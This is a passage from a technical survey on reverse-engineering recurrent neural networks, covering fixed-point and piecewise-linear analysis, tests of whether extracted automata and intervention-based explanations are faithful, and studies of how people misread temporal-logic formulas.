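A network with 100 units had to output the average of the last two input pulses, each of which could take any value in a range. It stored the two values as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Only two of these points were exactly fixed. At the others the network's state drifted, but too slowly to matter much in a trial of about 30 seconds. When Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, one for each slow point, the mean squared error was 0.0067 (a typical error of about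 0.08) for storing a new pulse and 0.074 (about 0.27) for moving the previous one into second place.

The last network had 200 units and produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, the state followed a circular path around a fixed point that was unstable in two directions. The linear approximation at that point rotated the state at close to the target frequency, even though the state never came near the point. Each of these fixed points exists only for its own input, so a search with the input set to zero would have missed them.

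### How a network adds up the words of a review

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied fixed-point analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. A linear network with two units can illustrate the mechanism the paper found. It updates its state h to h' = Jh + p, where J has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and p is the input from the current word. In this example, p is (2, 0) for "great", (−2, 0) for "bad" and (0, 0) for all other words.

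Without a push, every state with two equal numbers is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line. J has the eigenvalue 1 along this line and 0.5 in the direction (1, −1). The push from "great" is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along the line, and (1, −1), which halves with every further word. After "great", the state is (2, 0), then (1.5, 0.5), then (1.25, 0.75), and it approaches (1, 1). A later "bad" brings it back towards (0, 0). A word with the push (2, −2) would at first move the state further than "great" does, but its effect would fade to zero. In the long run, the position on the line is the number of times "great" has occurred minus the number of times "bad" has.

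Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate networks and simple recurrent networks on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The network they describe in most detail is an LSTM trained on Yelp. They found about 500 states of this network that barely changed from one step to the next when the input was zero. These states lay along a nearly straight curve that pointed in the same direction as the readout.

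At each of these points, the slowest direction had an eigenvalue very close to 1. The researchers convert each eigenvalue λ into a time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, which is the number of words after which about 37% of a push along that direction remains. The time constant was around 1,000 words for the slowest direction and around 100 for the next two, while most others were much shorter. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, after which 84% of a push remains if the time constant is 1,000 and 17% if it is 100.

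The slowest direction also ran along the line of fixed points. Positive words pushed the state one way along this line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The researchers conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. They found this mechanism in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, although the simple network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

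The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear model can perform nearly as well, but linearising the LSTM does not produce one that does.

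Counting words also ignores their order. On Yelp, a classifier based only on which words occur reached 93.4% accuracy, while the gated networks reached 95.1% to 95.8%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "not bad" account for the difference. On IMDB, however, the word-counting classifier did better than all four networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines order in a toy task, in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of words for four steps. A GRU trained on this task had the same line of slow points, and the study links the temporary effects of the two modifiers to other directions, along which the state decays quickly.

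A network with more than two classes must keep more than one score. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports earlier work which found that with N classes the attractors form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. The paper treats the line for positive and negative reviews as the simplest case.

A finite automaton describes such a network poorly. As with aⁿbⁿ, exact counting needs a separate state for each possible total. For reviews of up to 175 words that each add 1, 0 or −1, that is 351 states, and words with graded weights would require many more. If each cell covers several totals instead, the same word moves some of the hidden states in a cell to the next cell but not others, so the homomorphism condition fails. This may be one reason Dong and colleagues' automaton for IMDB reviews grew so large. A weighted automaton fits this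 mechanism better, since two states are enough to keep a running total.

### Switching states without separate attractors

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that imitate hidden Markov models. Unlike the network with three stored signs, which had an attractor for each memory, these networks do not have an attractor for each of the model's states. They receive random numbers at every step and must output sequences of three symbols with the same statistics as a given model. They receive no symbols from the source, so they have no observations from which to form belief states.

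The researchers trained simple recurrent networks with ReLU units on chains of two to five states, a model with three fully connected states and a cycle of four. In the two-state chain, one state almost always emits the symbol 1 and the other almost always emits 3, and the chain switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. Because a random sequence has no single correct answer, the loss function, the Sinkhorn divergence, compares a whole batch of generated sequences with a batch from the target model. The main analysis covers networks with 150 hidden units and 100 random inputs.

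Without input, the hidden state always settled at the same fixed point. With random input, it moved around a closed loop that grew with the variance of the input. For the two-state chain, the loop had two slow regions, one for each common output. The hidden state stayed in one region until noise carried it into a "kick-zone", from which it moved quickly and almost deterministically to the other.

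The researchers traced these jumps to particular units. Two groups of three "kick neurons" are inactive in the slow regions and become active as a jump begins, one group for each direction. Two larger populations, with about 70 units in total, accumulate the noise and excite one group while inhibiting the other.

Torre and colleagues tested this by intervening in the network. When they silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise to the population that drives them, the state stayed in its current slow region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity or their noise drive, the state overshot the other region. Interventions on units outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact. These results support the proposed mechanism much more strongly than a plot of the loop could.

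The mechanism does not closely follow the states of the hidden Markov model. For chains of three, four or five states, the network produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the readout axes line up with the loop, rather than by adding slow regions. But for the fully connected and cyclic models, it combined several loops of the same kind.

The timing of the switches may also differ. A two-state Markov chain leaves its current state with the same probability at every step, so very short stays are the most common. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests more regular stays. Three of their four measures of fit are the frequency of each symbol, the frequency of each pair of successive symbols and how often the output changes. A two-state chain could match the network on all three even if the lengths of their stays differed. The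 fourth measure compares whole sequences and might detect the difference, but comparing the distributions of stay lengths would test for it directly.

### Regions where the update is linear

For tanh and gated networks, a linear approximation holds only near the chosen point, but a ReLU unit is exactly linear as long as its input keeps the same sign. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs therefore defines a region of the hidden space in which the whole update is linear apart from a constant. Together, these regions form a partition of the hidden space that comes from the network itself.

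Consider a network with one unit and the update rule z' = 0.5z − 2·ReLU(z) + 1.

| Region | Update rule | Solution of z' = z | Fixed point in the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 0 | 0.5z + 1 | 2 | no |
| z > 0 | −1.5z + 1 | 0.4 | yes, unstable |

Solving one linear equation per region finds every fixed point without an optimiser. In this example, though, the fixed point explains little. From 0.1, the state moves to 0.85, −0.275, 0.863 and −0.294, and soon alternates between about 0.857 and −0.286. This cycle is stable because two steps multiply a deviation by 0.5 × −1.5 = −0.75. A graph of the visited regions, with an arrow for each transition, shows the alternation immediately.

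The regions do not automatically satisfy the homomorphism condition for an exact partition. States between 0 and 2/3 stay in the positive region for another step, while higher states move to the negative region. The graph therefore shows which transitions occur, but the current region alone does not always determine the next one.

A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2^100 regions. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, limit this number by making most of the units linear. Their network has M units, and its update rule is

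z' = Az + Wφ(z) + c,

where φ applies a ReLU to the last P units and leaves the rest unchanged. There are at most 2^P regions, whatever the size of M. With P = 2, for instance, a graph of the visited regions has at most four nodes.

Brenner and colleagues fitted these networks to time series from other systems, then studied the networks in place of those systems. They recovered compact descriptions of the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos, and readable symbolic codes for two empirical datasets. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) used the same design to find out where sequence tasks need nonlinear units. Networks with few ReLUs often did at least as well as fully nonlinear ones when there was little data or when the task required switching between linear regimes.

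### Removing redundant regions

Small networks of this kind can be hard to train, even when a suitable one exists. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, therefore start with ten ReLUs and later replace some with linear units. Each replacement removes the boundary that the ReLU created, so the regions on either side merge. Their method tries the possible sequences of replacements and rejects any that would merge two regions with different fixed points. It then retrains the smaller network, gradually changing the selected ReLUs into linear units and using the original network as a teacher.

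Under mild conditions, the linear fixed-point equation for a region has exactly one solution, so each region contains at most one fixed point. A network that reproduces Q fixed points must therefore have at least Q regions, and at least log₂ Q ReLUs. It may also need regions without fixed points to move the state from one place to another.

Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on four chaotic systems and on versions of Sussillo and Barak's memory task with two and three stored signs, with 30 random starts for each condition. The table shows how often training produced a minimal network.

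| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua system with 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system with 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system with 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 0% | 15% |
| Two stored signs | 48% | 92% |
| Three stored signs | 29% | 78% |

The right number of regions does not guarantee the right dynamics. The reduced networks placed about 99% of the fixed points correctly for three scrolls, but only 22% for the Dadras system, where the original networks had also misplaced some. On the memory tasks, they recovered all the stable memories but only 55% and 41% of the saddles in the expected grid. Trained networks can arrange their fixed points differently from that grid. For three stored signs, the grid has 27 points, 12 of which would have a single unstable direction, but Sussillo and Barak's trained network had 26 fixed points, including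 16 saddles with a single unstable direction.

Both groups of researchers designed their networks to be readable and trained them to imitate some other system. Explaining an arbitrary trained network is a different problem. One could fit an almost-linear network to the hidden states of an LSTM, but the resulting graph would describe the fitted network, and someone would still have to show that the LSTM works the same way.

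In a network made of linear pieces, the division into pieces may not matter. DynaMix is a forecasting model that combines several almost-linear networks. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) simplified the model in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* and found that they could make those networks fully linear while largely preserving its performance. Their final version has two parameters and forecasts mainly by finding the most similar earlier point in the data and using what came next, which a graph of DynaMix's ReLU regions would not have shown.

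### Changing inputs and testable predictions

Fixed-point analysis explains continuous memory better than an automaton does, but its results depend on which input the researcher holds constant. With zero input, the tanh neuron appears to store a bit indefinitely, but a weak constant input can slowly erase it. A network that reads text receives a new word at every step, so it may never come near the fixed points it has without input.

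Maheswaranathan and colleagues partly address this problem. In their networks, the average word vector is almost zero, and linearising around it gave the same results as linearising around zero. Zero input is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a neutral word, but not for a sequence of words that strongly affect one another. Torre and colleagues found that linearising around their network's single fixed point gave little insight, because the loop appears only with noise. They instead started many short runs from different states, measured how long the output stayed the same, and computed Jacobians at those states.

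Another weakness is that the analysis often ends with a picture. Researchers usually project the hidden states onto two or three directions and describe the shape they see, such as a line, a sheet or a loop. Readers may disagree about whether some points are close enough to a line, and the projection leaves out the other directions. A dynamical account can avoid this by predicting something measurable, such as how far each word moves the state along the line in the sentiment networks, or what silencing six named units does to Torre and colleagues' networks.

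Switching linear models predict a recurrent network's behavior over whole sequences. They use several linear systems and a rule that selects one at each step, like Sussillo and Barak's 2,000 systems for the moving average. In 2021, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo developed a version for reverse-engineering recurrent networks, based on the networks' Jacobians. These models can be run on new inputs and compared with the network step by step, but one with thousands of linear systems is no easier to understand than the network.

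Step-by-step accuracy can also be misleading. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, converted almost-linear networks trained on the Lorenz system into probabilistic switching models and adjusted the parameters to give short stretches of data a higher probability. The adjusted models did better on unseen stretches but reproduced the system's long-run behaviour less well. Neighbouring trajectories separate quickly in the Lorenz system, but largely stopped doing so in the adjusted models.

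## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The simplest way to test an explanation is to check how often its outputs match the network's, but the result depends heavily on the test strings. For example, a network that has learned G(a → X b) perfectly rejects 90.3% of strings of length ten, so an explanation that rejects every string matches it on the same share.

The two-state automaton that L* proposes first for this network is a better explanation. It ignores c, so it wrongly accepts acb, but it accepts every string the network accepts and rejects every string that ends in a. The table shows how often each explanation agrees with the network.

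| Test strings | "Reject everything" | Two-state automaton |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of length 5 | 71.2% | 78.6% |
| All strings of length 10 | 90.3% | 59.7% |
| All strings of length 20 | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Length 10, half accepted by the network and half rejected | 50.0% | 77.7% |

At length ten, the empty explanation ranks far above the one that captures part of the rule under uniform sampling, but below it under balanced sampling. A statistical guarantee like LEXR's does not remove this problem, because it holds only for the verifier's distribution.

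### Choosing better test strings

Balancing the sample stops an explanation from scoring well just by giving the more common answer. But most rejected strings in a balanced sample still break the rule in several places, which makes them easier to classify than near misses. For example, changing the first b in cabab to c gives cacab, which the network rejects and the two-state automaton accepts. The changes also need to vary. Michalenko and colleagues made all their negative examples by rearranging accepted strings, which left some of the automaton's states untested.

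Longer strings can reveal faults that short ones don't, such as the LSTM counter's failure, which appeared only above n = 256. Random long strings are of little use, however. At length 20, about 99% of them violate G(a → X b), usually within the first few symbols, and the remaining symbols test only whether the network keeps rejecting. A tester can instead use the automaton to choose symbols that avoid its dead state.

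Conformance testing chooses test strings systematically. The W-method, a classic version, builds each string from a prefix that leads to a particular state of the proposed automaton, a middle part, and an ending that distinguishes that state from others. The tester must assume a maximum number of states for the network's minimal automaton.

For the correct three-state automaton, the prefixes can be the empty string, a and ac, and the endings can be the empty string and b. If the network may need one more state than the automaton, the tests must use every string of up to two symbols as the middle part. This gives 52 different test strings, none longer than five symbols. The two-unit network has only four hidden states, so if it passes these 52 tests, it agrees with the automaton on strings of every length. The two-state automaton has 22 corresponding tests, including aab and acb, and it fails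 both.

Each further state that the network might have roughly triples the number of tests. A network with 50 units at 32 bits each is only guaranteed to have at most 2^1600 states, so testers cannot run a complete set of tests and have to sample from it. Conformance testing is still useful in practice. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined it with automata learning, using the learned model to guide the tests. They found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced, and suggest using such tests to look for inputs that a network misclassifies because it generalised badly.

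### Why an exact check is usually out of reach

Weiss and colleagues suspected that checking exact equivalence between a network and an automaton was intractable. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) examines this question for recurrent language models, which give each string a weight. The paper defines a model as consistent if these weights are probabilities that add up to 1 over all finite strings.

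| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do a ReLU model and a probabilistic automaton give every string the same weight? | undecidable |
| Do they agree on all strings of up to m symbols? | EXP-hard |
| Does a ReLU model give a weight above a threshold to any string that a given DFA accepts? | undecidable |
| Do a consistent model and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some string? | decidable |
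| Do they differ by more than c on some string of up to N symbols? | NP-hard |

The proof of the first result relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). A ReLU network with unlimited precision can simulate any program and switch on a particular unit when the program stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect that unit to the output. Until the unit switches on, the network assigns probability 1/2 to another *a* and 1/2 to the end of the string, as a certain one-state automaton does. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that could always check equivalence would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can compute a distance between them either, because a distance of 0 would mean that they are equivalent.

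Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but not easy. The proof of EXP-hardness uses an alphabet with a single symbol, so there are only m + 1 strings of length up to m, but m can be exponentially large in the number of digits needed to write it. In practice, a computer can run a small network on all 88,573 strings of up to ten symbols over {a, b, c}, but there are about 5.2 billion strings of up to 20 symbols and 309 trillion of up to 30.

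Property checking means answering the third question in the table, with the DFA describing the forbidden strings. This question is undecidable, which is why the method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues can prove violations but offers only a statistical guarantee when it finds none.

Consistency helps because it leaves little probability for unchecked strings. An algorithm can list strings until the network and the automaton have each assigned at least 1 − c of their total probability. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under both, so the two cannot differ by more than c on it. However, the list may be extremely long, and a small difference in probability may not be what the user cares about. For example, two models can both give almost no probability to long strings and still disagree completely about which long strings are possible.

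The NP-hardness proof also applies to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. It uses a network that has no working memory and gives all strings of the same length the same probability, so a simpler network would not make the problem easier. The automaton gives a string of n bits a higher probability the more clauses of a logical formula those bits satisfy. Finding the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton assign therefore means finding the assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

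Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether the undecidability results extend to tanh and sigmoid units. With finite precision, exact equivalence is decidable in principle, but the network's automaton is usually far too large to search. An exact check is still feasible if someone can prove the homomorphism condition. For the two-unit network, this means checking 12 updates, one for each combination of four hidden states and three symbols.

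### Testing continuations from each state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, propose two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two strings that lead to the same automaton state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two strings that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that separate those states.

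Vafa and colleagues compare a model with the true automaton for its domain. To judge an explanation, one can compare the network with the extracted automaton instead. The explanation that rejects everything has a single state, so ab and a lead to the same state. But the network accepts ab and rejects a, so the explanation fails the compression test despite its 90.3% agreement.

In one example, two players take turns dropping discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that chooses columns at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of board positions, because columns are rarely full. But it fails the distinction test completely, because it treats all positions alike.

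The main experiment used transformers, but the tests need only a model's outputs, so they would work the same way for recurrent networks. The researchers trained the transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The automaton's state is the current intersection and the destination.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Current intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
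|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model also has, and precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct. The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect.

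A linear decoder identified the current intersection from the shortest-path model's internal vectors 91% of the time, yet the model treated two routes to the same state alike in only 10% of cases. High decoding accuracy, which Michalenko and colleagues measured in recurrent networks, therefore does not guarantee that a network's behaviour depends only on the decoded state. In practice, replacing 1% of the turns with random valid ones reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

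A pair of strings fails the compression test if the model allows even one continuation after one string but not the other, so a model could get a low score from scattered small errors. Vafa and colleagues examined this by reconstructing a street map from each model's routes. They also added random errors to correct routes at the rate at which the random-walk model made them, and the map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. The scores also depend on a probability threshold, here 0.01, below which a continuation counts as forbidden.

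### Overwriting the hidden state

Two networks that accept the same language pass all these tests equally well, even if they work differently inside. Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the explanation predicts the effect.

Replacing the whole hidden state of a recurrent network reveals no more than an ordinary behavioural test. Suppose a tester runs the network on the string a, replaces its hidden state with the one from acb, and continues with b. The network carries forward only its hidden state, so the result is the same as for the string acbb. The tester learns more by replacing only part of the state.

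The explanation to test for the two-unit network is that w stores whether the last symbol was an a, and d stores whether an earlier a lacked its b. In each of the three tests in the table, one unit takes its value from a different string.

| Start with | Copy | State (w, d) changes | Next symbol | Verdict without the change | Predicted verdict | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | d from acb | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | b | accept | reject | reject |
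| a | w from acb | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | c | reject | accept | accept |
| acb | d from the empty string | (0, 1) → (0, 0) | c | reject | accept | accept |

The explanation passes all three tests. In the last one, copying d erases the record of an error, and the network continues as if no error had occurred. The formula G(a → X b) does not predict the results of these tests, because it does not mention the units. A network that stored Ready, Waiting and Dead in three separate units would be described by the same formula but would need different tests.

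Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network's output matches the prediction. Trained networks often spread a variable over many units, so testers use an invertible map to convert the hidden vector into new coordinates, overwrite some of these, and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues developed a method that finds a suitable map by gradient descent. However, the altered vector may be unlike any that the network normally produces. Makelov and colleagues have argued that such changes can activate otherwise dormant pathways, so the network may respond as predicted for reasons unrelated to its normal operation.

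### Several explanations that pass

More than one explanation can pass every intervention test. For the two-unit network, a second explanation could replace w with a variable x that is 1 if exactly one of w and d is 1. It contains the same information, since w can be recovered from x and d, but changing d alone now means something different. After acb, setting d to 0 in the first explanation leaves w at 0 and gives the state (0, 0). In the second, it leaves x at 1, so w must become 1 and the state is (1, 0). If the next symbol is c, the first explanation predicts "accept" and the second predicts "reject". Both predictions are correct because they are about different changes to the network.

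Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often such ambiguity arises in feedforward networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 parts that could each compute the function alone. The units in each part had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 across all the parts. The researchers also used interventions to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

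As the hidden layers grew from two to five units wide, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small noise that the researchers added, so there is little evidence to rule out a wrong interpretation. A tester can run a recurrent network on any number of strings, which gives far more evidence. If the network accepts a regular language, the minimal automaton for that language is also unique, so the ambiguity is in how the network encodes the automaton's states and what each part of the hidden vector does.

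In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task passes the intervention tests on any network that performs the task. They assume that there are countably many inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs apart and can produce every output, and that the network has enough units to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Kolen had a similar worry about the choice of cells in a partition.

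Some recurrent networks do not satisfy the assumption that different inputs produce different hidden states. The one-unit network with the rule h' = (h + x)/2 nearly satisfies it, because its hidden state records the whole input except any initial 0s. The two-unit network fails it, because it has only four hidden states for infinitely many strings. The theorem therefore does not cover networks that, like automata, reach the same state after different inputs.

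Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used language models of several sizes and a task in which the model must complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm under test first determines the order of the names and then chooses the right one. With a map made from a reversible neural network, the algorithm reached perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The map was powerful enough to perform much of the computation itself, and it had not simply memorised the answers, because the accuracy was measured on examples not used to train it.

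Explanations can also be ambiguous for lack of data. For example, Fronda and Abbas obtained two different formulas from 264 ten-second recordings of heartbeats. One classified a heartbeat as normal if the heart rate never dropped too quickly, and the other if it never rose too quickly. The first misclassified roughly 10% of recordings and the second roughly 7%. This kind of ambiguity is easier to resolve for a trained network, because a tester could construct a signal in which the heart rate rises quickly but never drops quickly, and run the network on it.

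### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to restrict the map, for example by allowing only linear maps. This would exclude the second explanation of the two-unit network, because no linear map can compute "exactly one of w and d". Linear maps also gave more sensible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task, while the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned.

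A network may store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would then miss a correct explanation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the complexity of a map against its accuracy. A practical safeguard is to repeat the search on an untrained network of the same design. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the result is weak evidence of what training produced.

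Another response is to prefer shorter descriptions. If the map's length counts too, this penalizes an explanation whose complexity has been moved into the map. Surprise accounting, a method for scoring explanations of a network's accuracy, follows a similar principle. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. They also discuss a stricter alternative, which requires an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify leaving any part out.

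We can also accept several explanations and choose between them according to purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only needs to predict a network's outputs can use any explanation that agrees with it on the relevant strings. An engineer who wants to fix a fault by changing a few units needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of that change. Stating the purpose makes the choice less arbitrary because it also determines which tests matter.

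### Attempts at a common benchmark

Researchers usually choose their own networks, test strings and measures, which makes it hard to compare methods. At a 2023 conference on grammatical inference, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues presented TAYSIR, a competition to find algorithms that turn transformers and recurrent networks into simple, interpretable representations. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) cites the competition, but later work on extraction has not adopted a common score. Michaud and colleagues count solved tasks, Torre and colleagues silence selected units, and Zhang and McCoy substitute hidden vectors, so their results cannot be combined into a single ranking.

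A shared set of networks and test strings would be enough to compare behavioural agreement. Comparing mechanistic faithfulness would also require networks whose designers know how they work, such as the two-unit network. Otherwise, when several explanations pass the same tests, the judges would have no independent way to tell which one is right.

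## Whether people can read the explanations

An explanation that matches the network in every test is still of little use to someone who misunderstands it. Papers on extraction seldom test whether people understand the explanations, and usually assume that smaller descriptions are easier to understand. Ghosh and Neider measure how easy a formula is to understand by its size, and justify this by citing other papers that do the same. They also call LTL "very close to plain English".

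In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. Three cited social-science research in support. None tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

### What size measures

Sizes cannot be compared across formalisms because each has its own unit. The table gives four descriptions of the language of G(a → X b).

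| Description | Unit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | distinct subformulas | 5 |
| Minimal automaton | states | 3 |
| The same automaton in weighted form | numbers in its vectors and matrices | 33 |
| Python test for "aa", "ac" and a final "a" | lines | 1 |

The program's one line of Python contains three conditions, and 22 of the weighted automaton's 33 numbers are zeros, so the program, which looks smallest, and the automaton, which looks largest, are closer in size than they appear.

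Size can mislead even within LTL. One formula for "an a occurs among the first six symbols" is

a ∨ X(a ∨ X(a ∨ X(a ∨ X(a ∨ X a)))).

Another way to write it is to start with φ = a and replace φ with φ ∨ X φ five times. The two formulas are equivalent and both have 11 distinct subformulas, but the formula above has 16 symbols, not counting brackets, and this one has 94. By this count, G(a → X(c U b)), with seven symbols, is also simpler than the equivalent formula that LEXR returned, which has nine. But a symbol count treats all operators alike, and people find some of them much harder than others.

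### How people misread LTL

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew LTL.

They collected questions and common errors from 90 students on a university logic course. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences satisfied a formula.

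| Participants | Errors, LTL to English | Errors, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading an extracted formula means translating it from LTL to English, which was easier than the reverse. Most of these translations were correct, so the comparison with plain English has some basis. But researchers who already knew LTL got about one in seven wrong, on formulas no more complicated than many of LEXR's.

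The operator U caused the most trouble. The formula a U b requires b to occur eventually, but about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 later students treated b as optional. Two of the researchers made the same mistake. One of LEXR's explanations was equivalent to F a ∧ G(a → (a U b)). A reader with this misconception would think the formula accepts baa, but it rejects baa because no b follows the last two a's.

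Some participants also believed that the left side of U must become false when the right side becomes true. This belief doesn't change how they read c U b on strings of letters, because a position cannot hold both c and b. But it matters when several things can be true at once, as with the coloured lights in most of the test questions.

Another common error was to add an "always" that the formula does not contain. Red → X X X Red restricts only sequences that start with the red light on, but several participants read it as a rule about every position. Others read

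G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red))

as "the red light blinks forever", although a sequence in which the light never comes on also satisfies it. G(a → X b) invites the same mistake, since it accepts strings with no a at all.

These questions concerned infinite sequences. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to finite sequences, the kind that recurrent acceptors read. The participants in the 2022 study also had no tool for checking their answers. Such a tool might have caught some errors, but Greenman and colleagues point out that it cannot help if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

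### Judging a formula against a goal

Readers usually need to do more than translate a formula. An engineer may want to know whether a network that follows the formula could ever do something unacceptable, which means considering everything the formula allows. Siu and colleagues tested this skill with signal temporal logic (STL) and a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who did not move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification of blue's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

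The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. They saw the specifications as STL formulas, as indented English text with every symbol translated, or as decision trees.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50% on average, because half of the 60 specifications were valid. Participants tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

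This bias can lead an engineer to approve a faulty network. Suppose every a must be followed immediately by b, and an extractor returns G(a → X(c U b)). The string ab satisfies both the requirement and the formula, so an engineer who checks only that string will approve the network. To find the problem, the engineer has to check a string such as acb, which satisfies the formula but violates the requirement.

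Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The experiment is also a rare direct test of whether smaller specifications are easier to understand. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Accuracy fell slightly as they grew, but neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. Siu and colleagues note that other factors may have hidden a real effect, and a wider range of sizes might reveal one. A formula with a thousand symbols is surely harder to read than F a, but the result gives little reason to prefer a formula with 20 symbols to one with 30 for readability alone.

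In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice would help. They gave 55 people a similar game with longer specifications, of 43 to 97 symbols, and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Each person judged ten specifications. One group only gave answers. The other two had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program checked that each path met the specification.

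| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% |
| Examples with feedback | 67% |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a real improvement of a few points, but its results make a large improvement from a single session unlikely. The overall average of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants in this study had fewer answers to choose from.

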